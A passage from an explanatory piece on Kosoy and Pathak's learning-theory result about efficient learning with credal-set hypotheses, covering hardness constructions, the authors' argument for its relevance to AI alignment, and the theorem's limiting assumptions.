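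Learning can be computationally hard even when the best arm is easy to identify from the hypothesis. In another construction, each hypothesis specifies a group of k people in a social network, and that group is the best arm. In every round, the adversary shows the learner the whole network, which is consistent with every group of k people who all know one another. The learner has to find such a group to get the full reward, and finding one is also NP-hard.

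### The case for relevance to alignment

Kosoy and Pathak see AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people want, as partly a learning problem. An AI system that acts for its users has only partial information about their goals and about the other agents around it, some of which may be as capable as it is. It therefore cannot assume realisability, and an agnostic guarantee may be unobtainable. Kosoy and Pathak conclude that such cases need efficient learners, and call their result a small step.

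Their theorem is still far from that setting. It assumes that the learner knows its reward function, whereas learning what users want is a large part of alignment. It also requires the rule to be linear and its solutions to pass well inside the outcome ball, not just touch its edge. If the hidden rule in the small example were y₁ = x, then at x = 1 the average outcome would have to be exactly (1, 0). Lowering y₁ to 0.99 would let y₂ fall to −0.14, so a tiny error in estimating the rule would cause a much larger error in the worst case. The regret bound grows with the inverse square of the condition's measure of distance from such cases.

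The benchmark is also weaker than the best arm in hindsight, so a learner can meet it while missing most of the available reward. In the game above, cooperating is worth 0 in the worst case and refusing is worth 0.2, so a learner that never cooperates has no regret, even if the opponent might have cooperated. The hypotheses give each arm one credal set for all rounds, so they cannot represent an opponent that copies the learner's last move. Appel and Kosoy's extension to reinforcement learning allows the environment to have states, which could record that move, but they do not give an efficient algorithm for it.
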